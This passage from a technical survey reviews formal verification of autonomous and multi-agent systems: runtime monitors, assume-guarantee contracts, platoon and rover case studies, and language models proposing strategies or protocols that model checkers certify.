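Ferrando and colleagues demonstrate the danger with a modified cruise control that always obeys the driver. Without assumptions, the model checker correctly rejects the claim that the car will eventually brake if conditions stay unsafe, because the driver can keep accelerating. The claim is true under the assumption that drivers accelerate only when it is safe. In the simulator, a driver who broke this assumption could make the car crash. The monitor logged an error when the unsafe acceleration began, but nothing in the system responded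 to it.

The rover simulation included a deliberate failure in which the mast did not open. The monitor reported the violation only when the rover issued its next command, because until then the missing perception might still have arrived. The constraints set no time limits, so the monitor would never report a violation if the rover kept waiting for the mast to open.

A shared description doesn't remove every mismatch either. The model checker's environment can change several perceptions at once, whereas the monitor reads one change at a time. For example, the road may become unsafe just as the driver stops accelerating. The model covers this case, but if the software reports the unsafe road first, the monitor raises an alarm because the driver briefly seems to be accelerating in unsafe conditions. The monitor also reads only the agent's perceptions, which can be wrong if a sensor is faulty.

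Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, add a response to the alarm. Their delivery robot shares a lane with an oncoming obstacle and must never be moving when the two collide. It brakes when the obstacle comes within the distance

d = v·t + w·t + b

where v is the robot's speed, t its braking time, w the assumed maximum speed of the obstacle, and b a safety margin. They used UPPAAL to verify that the robot stops in time if no obstacle is faster than w. A monitor then compares real obstacles with w. If it sees a faster one within a chosen reaction radius, the robot brakes immediately.

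In simulation, with w fixed at 0.2 metres per second, the monitor kept the robot safe in some situations that the proof did not cover. Collisions still happened in others, and if the obstacle was fast enough, the robot hit it even with a large reaction radius. For example, suppose that braking takes two seconds. The robot allows for an obstacle that travels 0.4 metres in that time, but one moving at 1 metre per second travels 2 metres. The monitor has to detect the higher speed early enough to make up the difference.

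The robot also collided with obstacles that respected the assumed speed limit if its reaction radius was too small. The monitor did not check the assumption that the robot reacts early enough, which was just as important as the one about speed. Aniculaesei and colleagues had also translated the verified model into Python by hand and left out the robot's ability to change lanes, so the program they tested differed slightly from the model they had verified.

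### Monitors that see only part of the system

A standard monitor receives a list of the propositions that are true at each step and treats everything else as false. That is a mistake if a sensor can miss things. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, use a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. In one run, the rover is at barrel 1, and at the next step it is at barrel 2 and heading back to base. The monitor receives no report of a cut in a barrel or of gamma radiation. A standard monitor reaches two verdicts:

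- "At some point the rover finds no cut in a barrel and goes on to the next one" is true.
- "The rover never heads back to base without gamma radiation" is false.

If the camera was blocked and the radiation sensor was switched off, neither verdict is justified, because there may have been a cut and the rover may have had good reason to turn back.

The remedy is to give the monitor two propositions for each fact, such as "cut" and "no cut". If neither arrives, the monitor treats the fact as unknown. If it cannot tell some facts apart, for instance because its sensor detects radiation but not the type, it groups them into one class with a single pair of propositions.

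In *Give Me a Hand*, Ferrando and Malvone define six verdicts for such a monitor. They depend on whether the observed run can still turn out to satisfy the formula, to violate it, or to leave it undefined for lack of information:

| Verdict | Can still be satisfied | Can still be violated | Can still be undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | yes | no | no |
| false | no | yes | no |
| undefined | no | no | yes |
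| unknown, but not false | yes | no | yes |
| unknown, but not true | no | yes | yes |
| unknown | yes | yes | yes |

With the camera blocked, the property about cuts becomes "unknown, but not false". A later barrel could still make it true, but nothing can show that the rover failed to do what was required at barrel 1. The property about turning back becomes "unknown, but not true", because a later step could still violate it, but nothing can explain the rover's return.

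Ferrando and Malvone prove that when the monitor with partial information returns "true" or "false", a monitor with full information would return the same verdict. The other four verdicts are inconclusive. In assumption monitoring, this distinction is important because a standard monitor whose sensor cannot detect the relevant events can report that an assumption still holds when it has no evidence either way.

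More information can make some of the open verdicts conclusive. The "rational" monitor in the 2024 paper can change what it observes while it runs, whereas an ordinary monitor can only use the information it receives. Monitors could also share what they observe, but sharing uses bandwidth and computing time, and a monitor's owner may want to keep some of its information private. Ferrando and Malvone therefore propose to treat the monitors as agents, each with the goal of gathering enough information to check its own formula, and to use model checking to determine which monitors should share what.

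## Using different tools for different parts of a system

Besides dividing one property between a model checker and a monitor, engineers can divide the system itself. A robot contains several kinds of software, and no single formalism describes all of them well. Robotics researchers typically match parts to tools like this:

| Part of the system | Tool | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete decisions | model checker for agent programs | Does the rover ever choose a waypoint that it believes is dangerous? |
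| Timing and motion | timed or hybrid automata | Does a lane change always end within 25 seconds? |
| Algorithms | program prover | Does the planner return only obstacle-free routes? |
| Message passing | process algebra | Does every request eventually get a reply? |
| Code that nobody can prove correct | runtime monitor | Has a sensor just reported a negative wind speed? |

A timed automaton is a finite state machine with clocks. A hybrid automaton also has quantities, such as position and speed, that change continuously according to equations. A process algebra describes programs by the sequences of events they can perform together.

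### Decisions without the physical world

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) separates a system's decisions from its motion. Hybrid automata can describe both at once, but checking them becomes very slow when the decisions involve complex reasoning. Dennis and colleagues therefore put the decisions into a separate program, written in GWENDOLEN, an agent language with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. They prove that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe, rather than proving that nothing bad ever happens.

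The model checker AJPF runs the agent's actual code with every combination of the inputs selected for the check. Explicit assumptions about the physical world are added later. In one example, a robot searches a 3 × 3 grid for a buried person. AJPF verified that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. A theorem prover then derived that the robot finds the person, assuming that its sensors and motors work and that the person stays put. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the person could keep moving to squares the robot has just left.

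Running real code makes this kind of checking slow. For a satellite moving into position in a formation, AJPF took 10 seconds to explore 33 states when no thruster could fail. When any of three thrusters could fail, it took 79 minutes to explore 16,609 states, or about 3.5 states per second. But the checking found errors that simulation and hardware tests had missed. For example, the agent had no plan for a thruster that reported a fault again after a successful repair.

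*Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) describes a process for verifying programs in another agent language without running the code inside the checker. The process generates a transition system from the agent's specification and passes it to the model checker NuSMV. It can also generate a version with probabilities for Storm, a probabilistic model checker. The experiments use a real logistics system with three mobile robots.

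Dennis and colleagues also connected an agent to an existing proof about motion. Other researchers had used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that cars do not collide if each accelerates only at a safe distance from the car in front. Dennis and colleagues wrote a cruise-control agent with goals such as reaching the speed limit, and verified that it accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe.

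The two results combine only if the software calculates "safe" correctly, which the paper states as an assumption. Suppose the rear car accelerates at rate A for a reaction time ε and then brakes at rate b, while the front car brakes at rate B. If their speeds are v and w, the gap must exceed

v²/2b − w²/2B + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The formula printed in the paper leaves out εv, the distance the rear car covers at its original speed before it can brake. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with A = 2, b = B = 5 and ε = 0.5, the full formula requires a gap of more than 21.35 metres, while the printed one requires more than 0.35 metres. The proof about the agent succeeds with either formula because it concerns only whether the agent believes "safe", not what makes that belief true.

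### Vehicle platoons

In a platoon, a professional driver steers the first vehicle and the others follow automatically. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) used AJPF to verify each vehicle's decisions and UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, to verify the timing of the whole platoon.

To join in the middle, a vehicle sends a request to the leader. The leader tells the vehicle behind the intended place to open a gap of about 17 metres, and agrees to the request once the gap exists. The joining vehicle's driver then changes lanes by hand. After that, automatic speed control takes over, followed by automatic steering when the vehicle is less than 20 metres from the one in front.

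AJPF checked the code of a single follower, with the rest of the platoon reduced to the messages that could arrive. Some properties took about 12 hours. They include:

- If the vehicle never believes that the leader has agreed, it never starts to change lanes.
- If it never believes that it has changed lanes, it never switches on automatic speed control.
- If it never believes that it is close enough to the vehicle ahead, it never switches on automatic steering.
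- If it requests to join, receives agreement and is not yet in the right lane, it eventually starts to change lanes.

Checking the first property also detects a vehicle that changes lanes before the agreement arrives. A run in which the agreement arrives after the lane change does not violate the property, but AJPF also explores the run in which the agreement never arrives. The vehicle would change lanes in that run too, which violates the property.

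UPPAAL checked a leader and three vehicles in less than 3 seconds. It verified that a vehicle receives agreement only after the gap has opened, and that joining takes 50 to 90 seconds and leaving takes 30 to 50. These intervals do not quite match the durations in the model, where changing lanes takes 15 to 25 seconds and adjusting the spacing or closing up takes 5 to 15 seconds each time. The shortest times for joining add up to 30 seconds, not 50, and the paper does not explain the difference.

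The argument that joins the two halves is a theorem, stated for two vehicles. Let A₁ and A₂ be the agents, V₁ and V₂ the physical vehicles, and C the communication between them. V₁′, V₂′ and C′ are versions without timing, and A₁′ and A₂′ are automata that keep only the agents' inputs and outputs. The theorem has three premises:

- V₁′ | A₁ | C′ ⊨ φ
- V₂′ | A₂ | C′ ⊨ φ
- V₁ | A₁′ | C | A₂′ | V₂ ⊨ τ

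Here φ is the property about beliefs and decisions, and τ is the property about timing. The conclusion is that the complete system satisfies both.

The first two premises carry over because removing the time limits only adds possible runs. If φ holds on all the runs without time limits, it holds on the runs of the real system. Adding the second vehicle doesn't affect φ, which concerns the beliefs and actions of one agent. The third premise carries over because the agents' code contains no clocks and Kamali and colleagues treat its computation as instantaneous, so each simplified agent has the same timing as the original. The argument doesn't cover properties that mix the two parts, such as "the vehicle believes within five seconds that the lane is clear".

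The weakest point is the simplified agent, which the researchers wrote by hand. If it lacked a message that the real code can send, UPPAAL would verify a platoon that behaves differently from the real one. To reduce this risk, they extracted temporal formulas that describe the automata's behaviour and verified them on the code. They also had to leave out the procedures for delayed communication, which a platoon probably needs most when something goes wrong, because AJPF could not verify any property with them included.

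The platoon model covers distances but not which vehicle occupies which part of the road. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) adds a third part to describe this. A vehicle's reservation is the space it needs to operate safely. Before changing lanes, a vehicle claims space in the new lane, and it turns the claim into a reservation once it decides that the change is safe.

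### Four tools on one rover

The Curiosity study by Cardoso and colleagues goes furthest in matching tools to parts. A simulated Mars rover patrols three waypoints. It should skip a waypoint while radiation there is high, and keep its arm and mast closed in strong wind. An agent written in GWENDOLEN makes the decisions. The wheels, arm and mast each have a client program that passes on the agent's commands and a server program that executes them.

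| Tool | Part | What it checked |
|---|---|---|
| AJPF | the agent's code | After a command to move to A, B or C, the agent eventually believes it is there. |
| Dafny, a language with a built-in prover | a model of how the agent responds to its surroundings | The agent selects no action until wheels, arm and mast are ready. The rover is never at B while radiation there is too high. The environment counts as "fine" if wind and radiation are both below 5. |
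| FDR4, a checker for the process algebra CSP | the clients and servers | A command starts on the correct server. The client eventually gets a result. The agent learns that the server is ready and later receives the result. |
| ROSMonitoring | messages in the running simulation | Wind and radiation readings are positive, and the environment counts as "fine" if both are below 5. |

Cardoso and colleagues don't report any errors that the tools found or how long the tools took to run. Their study therefore shows that four tools can cover one robot, but not how much each contributed. They chose monitoring because the robot's software is written in C++ and Python, and they considered it infeasible to formally verify that code.

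The monitor provides one link between the tools by checking at runtime a condition that the Dafny model relies on. Cardoso and colleagues leave linking the other results to future work, and this gap affects the most important safety property. The Dafny proof that the rover stays away from B during high radiation covers a separate model of the decisions, not the GWENDOLEN program that controls the rover. The AJPF properties given in the paper concern only whether the rover arrives.

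The condition on the environment is also one-way. It requires calm weather to count as "fine" but allows a storm to count as "fine" too. The Dafny proof and the monitor, as printed, would both miss that error.

### Contracts between the parts

A common contract language was the next step. Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, presented an early version of the contracts described earlier, with an assumption and a guarantee for each component. Their example is a rover with a detector that lists obstacles, a planner that produces a set of possible routes, and an agent that picks one. The planner and the agent are enough to show a complete derivation:

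| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Every point on the obstacle list contains an obstacle. | Every route in the set avoids the obstacles, and its points form a connected path. |
| Agent | Every route in the set avoids the obstacles. | The chosen route is in the set, and no route in the set is shorter. |

Write P and P* for the planner's assumption and guarantee, and Q and Q* for the agent's.

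1. P → F P\*. The team proved the planner's contract in Event-B.
2. Q → F Q\*. They verified the agent's contract on a GWENDOLEN program.
3. The planner's output is the agent's input, so both contracts refer to the same set of routes.
4. P\* → Q. The planner guarantees two things, and the agent assumes the first of them.
5. From 1 and 4, P → F Q. With 2, this gives P → F F Q\*, which is the same as P → F Q\*.

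So if the obstacle list is correct, the agent eventually chooses a route that is as short as any in the set. But the rule keeps only the last component's guarantee, so the conclusion does not cover obstacles. To show that the chosen route is safe, an engineer has to bring back P\* or add safety to the agent's guarantee.

The contracts for the full rover do not establish that the agent returns the shortest path from start to goal, although Cardoso and colleagues summarise the result that way. If the planner offers routes of 9 and 12 squares but misses one of 7, the agent can choose the route of 9 and every contract still holds.

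Luckcuck and colleagues turned this idea into a contract language, RCL, and a tool, VANDA, that generates runtime monitors from the contracts. Their nuclear inspection robot has 12 waypoints to visit and four nodes:

| Node | Contract in brief | How they checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | It outputs exactly one position. | code review |
| Navigation | It reports arrival if the robot is at the position it was told to reach. | 47 simulated drives |
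| Agent | It inspects each waypoint, then moves to the next one or to the exit. | AJPF |
| Radiation sensor | It labels readings green below 120, orange from 120 and red from 250. | proof by hand |

The evidence for navigation is weaker than Luckcuck and colleagues suggest. The robot stopped 21.4 centimetres from its target on average, and 43 centimetres away in the worst case. They set a tolerance of 25 centimetres in each direction and conclude that the node meets its contract. But that tolerance allows a distance of at most about 35 centimetres, measured diagonally, so at least one drive ended outside it. The reported standard deviation of 4 millimetres is also impossible, because the best and worst results differed by 35 centimetres.

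Translating the agent's contract for AJPF exposed a different problem. The contract requires the robot to inspect each waypoint it reaches, but the program's "inspect" action does not name a waypoint. An agent that skipped waypoint 4 could still satisfy the translated property by inspecting waypoint 5. The researchers added a version of the property that requires the agent to believe it has inspected the correct waypoint.

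Another clause is wrong in the contract itself. It should require the robot to go to the exit if radiation is dangerous or no waypoints remain. As written, it applies to every number i and requires the robot to go to the exit if there is no waypoint i + 1. Since there is no waypoint 13, the condition is always true for i = 12, so the robot would always have to head for the exit. That contradicts the clause about inspecting waypoints, so no agent could satisfy the whole contract.

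The checks did not reveal this error because neither used the clause as written. The researchers simplified it by hand for AJPF, and VANDA's printed monitor leaves out the part about remaining waypoints. A formal translation would have kept the contradiction in both checks, and someone would probably have noticed it.

The contract is also more cautious than the mission's requirements. Under the requirements, the robot must inspect every waypoint unless radiation is red, but the contract also sends it to the exit when radiation is orange, which can leave required waypoints uninspected.

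Contracts make it easier to replace a part. Luckcuck and colleagues wrote a second version of the agent in Dafny and proved that it meets its specification, without changing the other nodes. The monitors added negligible time to the robot's mission, averaged over 30 runs. They check only guarantees, so if a reading from the environment violates an assumption, the monitor may report a faulty node when the cause is outside the software.

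### Planning by learning, then checking

Engineers can also divide the work between planning a mission and carrying it out. Gu does this in *Controller Synthesis and Verification for Multi-Agent Systems* for an autonomous quarry, a test case from Volvo's construction equipment company. A wheel loader digs up stones, and trucks carry them first to one crusher and then to another. The vehicles must recharge when their batteries run low and move all the stones before a deadline.

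Gu's first planning tool, TAMAA, models the vehicles' movements and tasks as timed automata and uses UPPAAL to search for a run that meets the requirements, which can then serve as a plan. If the search finds no such run, the mission is impossible in that model. As the number of agents grows, the state space becomes too large to search.

The second method, MCRL, first simulates random runs and uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, to fill a table with an estimated reward for each action in each state. Each vehicle takes the action with the highest estimated reward that does not conflict with the other vehicles' actions. UPPAAL then exhaustively checks the model restricted to these choices, which has far fewer states than the full model.

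Bad learning cannot lead UPPAAL to approve a bad plan, because the final check covers every run that remains. But if that check fails, the mission may still be possible with a plan that the table rules out. So unlike exhaustive search, MCRL cannot reliably show that a mission is impossible.

In Gu's experiments, MCRL's computing time grew linearly with the number of agents, while the computing times of TAMAA and UPPAAL STRATEGO, an existing tool for finding strategies, grew exponentially. In *Verifiable and Scalable Mission-Plan Synthesis for Multiple Autonomous Agents*, Gu, Enoiu and colleagues (2020) report that MCRL performed better than both when there were more than three agents. A later version, MoCReL, can also compress strategies. In *Mission Planning for Multiple Autonomous Agents under Complex Road Conditions*, Gu, Baranov and colleagues (2022) reduced some strategies to 0.05% of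 their original size without losing correctness.

Gu models how the vehicles carry out a plan using hybrid automata based on Newton's laws, with obstacles that can appear unexpectedly. Statistical checking showed that the vehicles usually avoided the obstacles and reached their targets, but failed when an obstacle rushed straight at them. Planning and execution do not yet exchange information in real time. A plan proven to meet the deadline with the assumed travel times may still miss it if a truck has to make a detour.

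### Neural networks inside agents

AJPF can explore an agent's decisions because a programmer wrote them as explicit rules. A neural network's output instead depends on thousands or millions of learned numbers. Alessio Lomuscio's group at Imperial College London translates the network and the rest of the agent into a single system of constraints. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) does this for agents that perceive through a network and choose actions through ordinary control logic.

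Each unit in these networks computes y = max(0, x), where x is a weighted sum of its inputs. The unit can be described exactly by four linear inequalities and one variable δ, which must be 0 or 1:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ x + Mδ
- y ≤ M(1 − δ)

M is at least as large as the largest absolute value x can take. If δ is 0, the second and third inequalities force y = x. If δ is 1, the first and last force y = 0. For example, when x = −3, only δ = 1 works, so y is 0, and when x = 5, only δ = 0 works, so y is 5.

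To check several time steps, the program copies the constraints for each step and adds more to describe how the environment changes. A solver then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints and violate the property. This is bounded model checking with the network included in the formula. Within the chosen number of steps, the answer is exact, and the method covers ATL formulas about what coalitions can achieve.

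The limit on steps is necessary because, without one, even whether such a system can reach a given condition is undecidable, as the same researchers proved in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (2020).

The test case is VerticalCAS, a prototype that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. It consists of nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 units, and gives new advice every second. Ten seconds of advice, using one network each second, involves 1,000 units, each with its own δ. A second aircraft with the same system doubles that number. Networks that recognise objects in camera images can have millions of units, so these exact constraints are currently more practical for small controllers than for vision.

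### Moving agents with maps and sensors

Engineers used to have to write hybrid automata by hand to apply them to many agents. Verse, a framework from the University of Illinois, generates them from Python code. The paper *Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) gives the framework's first full formal semantics and proves that the runs of a scenario correspond exactly to the executions of the generated automaton.

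A scenario consists of agents, a map and sensors. On a two-lane road, for instance, a car's decision code chooses between "cruise", "switch left" and "switch right". The map determines what each choice means at the car's current position. From the right lane, "switch left" leads onto a path to the other lane, but the car can't "switch right" because the map has no path there. Because the geometry is in the map, the same decision code can run on a different road.

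Agents cannot read one another's state directly, so they rely on sensor readings. If a sensor is noisy, Verse covers every reading the noise could produce. Suppose a car switches lanes when the gap ahead is below 31 metres, the real gap is 32 metres and the sensor can be wrong by 2 metres. The reading could be 30 metres, so the analysis has to allow for a lane change.

Verse then computes the set of positions and speeds that the agents can reach, checking the safety conditions as it goes. In the two-lane example, each car has three possible intentions and four types of path, so there are up to 12 combinations for one car and up to 12⁷, or about 36 million, for seven. Verse avoids listing them all by creating a new branch only when the agents can reach it.

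On a standard laptop, Verse verified a scenario with 7 agents and 37 modes in 90 seconds. Li and colleagues report that in multi-agent scenarios it was about ten times as fast as JuliaReach, an established tool for this kind of analysis. But Verse computes looser sets, which include more states that the agents can never reach. This does not cause it to miss collisions, but it can cause false alarms.

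In Verse, agents can influence each other only when one of them switches mode. Verse therefore cannot directly model a car that continuously adjusts its speed to the car ahead, as in a platoon. An engineer would have to approximate the car's behaviour with modes such as "speed up" and "slow down". The analysis also covers only what can happen on some run, not what a coalition of agents can guarantee.

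### Joining proofs inside one logic

Verse combines the parts by translating them all into one automaton. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the separate languages and combines their proof rules in a single logic. In a dynamic logic, the formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every run of program α that ends. Separate dynamic logics already exist for Java programs and for systems that move according to differential equations. The new framework can combine them, so α may be a Java controller followed by the motion of a car.

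The delivery vehicle and robot arm discussed earlier show why this could help. Let "control" be the vehicle's program, "swing" the physical motion of the arm, and "safe" the condition that the arm does not hit the vehicle. The goal is [control; swing] safe. One way to prove it is to find a condition ψ that links the two parts:

- [control] ψ, proved with the rules for programs
- ψ → [swing] safe, proved with the rules for motion

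If ψ is "the vehicle's speed is zero", both proofs must refer to the same variable for speed. Showing only that the program sent a stop command isn't enough to complete the first proof.

Teuber and colleagues proved their rules sound in the proof assistant Isabelle. They also showed that, under common assumptions, proving something about a combined system is no harder in principle than reasoning about its parts and the data they share. Their case study is a Java controller that steers a model of a car.

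The framework requires a dynamic logic with proof rules for every part. Simulated drives, code reviews and AJPF searches do not supply proofs in this form. Engineers would therefore still need contracts to connect the evidence for a robot like the one in the nuclear store, and someone would have to check that each contract means the same thing on both sides.

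## Language models that propose and checkers that certify

In most of the combinations so far, people supply the ideas, such as an invariant, an assumption or the division of a goal among agents. A language model can propose them instead, and a checker then accepts or rejects each proposal. This is useful because finding a strategy or protocol that works can take an enormous search, while checking one takes far less computation. The checker rejects bad proposals, so the model's mistakes cannot produce a false "yes".

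This approach cannot show that no candidate works, because even after the checker rejects a thousand candidates, the next one may still work. Proving that none works requires another method, such as an exhaustive search or the full-information check.

### Strategies short enough to write down

Jamroga, Malvone and Murano introduced natural strategies to describe plans that a person could remember and follow. A memoryless natural strategy is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The agent performs the action of the first rule whose condition is true. The last condition is always true, so the list covers every state. A warehouse robot might follow this one:

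1. If the battery is low, drive to the charger.
2. If there is a package on board, drive to storage.
3. Otherwise, wait.

The complexity of a strategy is the number of symbols in its conditions, which is 3 here if the always-true condition counts as one symbol. NatATL is a version of ATL in which ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≤k ψ means that coalition A can guarantee ψ with natural strategies whose total complexity is at most k.

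Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, give an upper bound on the number of memoryless candidates. With p propositions, b Boolean connectives and a actions, it grows like

(p + b)^(k²) × a^k

For four propositions, three connectives and three actions, this bound is about a billion for k = 3 and 2 × 10^89 for k = 10. It is very loose, because it allows k conditions of k symbols each, although the whole list may contain only k symbols. For a single agent, a tighter count gives fewer than 42^k lists, because each symbol is one of seven, may or may not end a condition, and may come with one of three actions. That is about 74,000 lists for k = 3, but still 1.7 × 10^16 for k = 10. A program that tested a billion lists per second would need more than six months to test that many.

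If k is fixed, model checking NatATL with memoryless strategies is in P. If k is part of the input, the problem is Δ2P-complete, as is model checking ATL with imperfect information. The model here has full information, so the difficulty comes entirely from the requirement that the strategy be short.

The tool by Aruta and colleagues replaces the enumeration with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model:

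1. A program writes the model, the coalition, the formula and k into a prompt.
2. Qwen3-32B replies with a list of rules for each coalition member, or with no strategy.
3. A parser rejects replies that have the wrong format, mention unknown actions or lack a final rule.
4. VITAMIN, a model checker for multi-agent systems, checks that the rules stay within k, use only available actions and achieve the goal whatever the other agents do.
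5. If VITAMIN accepts the rules, the answer is "yes", and the rules are the proof. If not, the tool looks at the ordinary ATL formula, which allows strategies of any length.
6. If the ATL formula is false, no strategy exists and the tool stops. If it is true, Qwen3-32B receives feedback, for instance that an action is unavailable in some state, and tries again.

In Aruta and colleagues' printed algorithm, Qwen3-32B makes its first attempt before the ATL check, so the check can prevent only later attempts on hopeless instances. They nevertheless call the check a pre-filter that keeps the language model from working on such instances.

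A positive ATL model-checking result does not show that a natural strategy exists. Suppose a robot must turn left in one room and right in another, and the same propositions are true in both rooms. An ordinary full-information strategy can treat the rooms differently, but a natural strategy can't, however large the complexity bound k is, because any condition that is true in one room is also true in the other.

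### What the 92% and the timings measure

Aruta and colleagues built a dataset of 4,211 instances. Five experts modelled scenarios from areas such as robotics, logistics and traffic management. The researchers then generated variants automatically by renaming agents and actions, altering formulas or redirecting transitions. Many instances are therefore similar, though the researchers kept all variants of one original in the same part of the data.

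The reported accuracy of 92% comes from 1,411 instances, with 41 "false positives" and 72 "false negatives", labels used here in an unusual sense. A false positive is a proposal that VITAMIN rejected, so the tool never returned a wrong "yes". A false negative is a case where the tool found no strategy although the ATL formula is true, and in some of these cases there may be no natural strategy to find. The ATL check, not Qwen3-32B, proves the true negatives. The accuracy also excludes 51 instances in which the reply was cut off at the limit of 8,192 tokens. Counting those as failures lowers it to 89%.

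For comparison, Aruta and colleagues use NatSTV, an existing tool by Kaminski, Kurpiewski and Jamroga that searches for natural strategies without a language model.

| Tool | States | Agents in coalition | Largest k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatSTV | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0.8 s |
| NatSTV | 8 | 2 | 8 | 12 s |
| NatSTV | 10 | 3 | 8 | 96 s |
| NatSTV | 12 | 3 | 10 | 313 s |
| NatSTV | 14 | 3 | 10 | timeout |
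| Qwen3-32B with VITAMIN | 6 | 2 | 3 | 70 s |
| Qwen3-32B with VITAMIN | 10 | 2 | 5 | 80 s |
| Qwen3-32B with VITAMIN | 20 | 5 | 10 | 120 s |
| Qwen3-32B with VITAMIN | 50 | 11 | 100 | 200 s |

The two programs do different jobs, so the new tool's large apparent advantage in scalability in the table may be misleading. An exhaustive search can also determine that no such strategy exists, while the new tool stops when it finds a strategy or runs out of attempts. The table has no pair of rows that tests both tools with the same states, coalition and k, and it gives times without success rates. The token limit also caps how long Qwen3-32B can spend on each attempt, so the slow growth in time doesn't mean that larger instances are only slightly harder.

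The bound of 100 in the last row makes a strategy easier to find. Any list with complexity 10 also satisfies it, so raising k can only add solutions. But for a program that enumerates candidates, a larger k means exponentially more work.

A fairer test would run both tools on the same instances, with known answers and equal bounds. It would also include a simple baseline, in which an ordinary program tries to compress a winning full-information strategy into a few rules. Backward labelling already produces such a strategy, state by state, whenever one exists. Aruta and colleagues don't report this baseline, so it is unclear how much the language model contributes.

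They name context length and GPU memory as the limits on the size of the model. Both depend on the proposer, and a stronger language model could replace Qwen3-32B without changing the checker or what a "yes" means.

### Repairing a protocol for a team of agents

Agents built on language models often share files, tools and message channels, so they can block one another as other concurrent programs do. In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the same asymmetry to these agents: "generating a correct concurrent protocol is hard, but checking one is mechanical".

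Their pipeline starts from a task description in ordinary language. Claude Opus 4.6 first writes a topology, which lists the agents, the locks on shared resources, and the one-way message channels with the labels each may carry. It then writes every agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation close to pseudocode that a translator turns into the specification language TLA+. Where an agent must use its judgement, for instance to approve a draft or ask for changes, the program contains both branches.

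TLC, the model checker for TLA+, explores every branch and every order of the agents' steps, by default with at most three messages waiting in a channel. It checks for two agents holding the same lock, deadlocks, locks that are never released, and messages still unread when the agents finish. If TLC finds a fault, it returns the sequence of steps that led to it, and the language model uses that sequence to repair the program.

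In one task, seven agents produce a survey paper. TLC found a deadlock 97 steps into the first draft of the program. The data analyst served one request from each researcher and then stopped. When the reviewer asked a researcher for changes, the researcher sent the analyst a second request, which went unread. The researcher then waited for the analyst, the reviewer for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer. In the repaired program, the analyst tracks which researchers have finished instead of counting requests. After a similar repair to the reviewer, TLC explored 7.7 million states and found no fault.

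The benchmark has 48 tasks with 3 to 7 agents. Thirty protocols passed on the first attempt, and the other 18 passed after at most four repairs. Only 4 of the 16 hardest tasks passed on the first attempt. All nine tasks that use locks but no messages passed on the first attempt, probably because taking locks in a fixed order is a textbook solution. Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 repair attempts.

Every final check took less than 60 seconds. The three that took more than 30 seconds were all on models with over two million states, although Xia and colleagues conclude that checking time does not follow the number of states. Other factors also matter, since another model with the same number of agents, locks and states as the slowest one took less than 30 seconds.

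After the check, each agent receives its own PlusCal steps in its prompt. A monitor rejects any operation that uses a lock, channel or label outside the topology. Xia and colleagues compared this arrangement with three others in 3,456 runs, using two smaller language models and up to two injected faults per run. The results for the stronger of the two, gpt-5-mini, were:

| How the team ran | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
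|---|---|---|
| Protocol in the prompts, monitor checks the topology | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Protocol in the prompts, no topology check | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator handles all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Free chat, no protocol | 29.3% | 32.6% |

In a livelock, agents keep acting without making progress. The mediator prevented the most deadlocks, but it could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly, and more than half of its runs left something unfinished.

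With the weaker model, gpt-5-nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points in the arrangements with a monitor or mediator and by 30 to 36 points in the other two. Xia and colleagues attribute this difference to the verified protocol. But the agents without a topology check had prompts derived from the same protocol, so enforcement must account for most of the difference.

A separate experiment isolated the effect of verification by comparing, for each of 15 tasks, a protocol that had failed TLC with one that had passed, both under the same monitor. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 42 of 135 runs (31.1%) with the failed protocols and 19 of 135 (14.1%) with the verified ones, and average completion rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The comparison requires a faulty draft, so it excludes tasks whose first draft passed.

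One of the faulty drafts allowed a developer to hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and a test runner to hold the build server while waiting for the repository. This circular wait never caused a deadlock in nine runs, so a team relying on those runs would have missed it. But with two injected faults, the draft completed only 70.8% of its objectives, compared with 100% for the repaired version.

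### Why a verified team can still fail

The monitor checks which locks and channels an agent uses, but not in what order. Suppose the protocol requires two agents to take lock A before lock B. If one of them takes B first, the monitor allows it, because both locks are in the topology. If the other agent already holds A, each waits for the lock the other holds. Xia and colleagues attribute the deadlocks that remain under the monitor to such deviations. They suggest that the monitor could also track each agent's position in its program. That would catch these deviations, but it might also take away some of the freedom that let agents recover from failed tools.

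TLC did not check liveness either. Xia and colleagues left it out on purpose, because a reviewer may legitimately reject drafts forever and requiring termination would rule that out. But the deadlock check only detects states in which no agent can move. If two agents wait for each other while two more exchange drafts endlessly, TLC reports no error. A protocol in which every agent stops immediately would also pass all the checks, without doing the task.

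The results hold for a fixed team and short message queues. Xia and colleagues re-ran five of the hardest tasks with limits of three, five and seven waiting messages. Four passed at all three limits. The fifth exceeded 300 seconds even at the default limit of three, so its earlier success in under a minute presumably relied on a lower limit or a simpler model. When TLC ran out of time, some repairs simplified the model of how agents retry failed steps but kept the full retries in the running system, so the proof does not cover everything the agents do.

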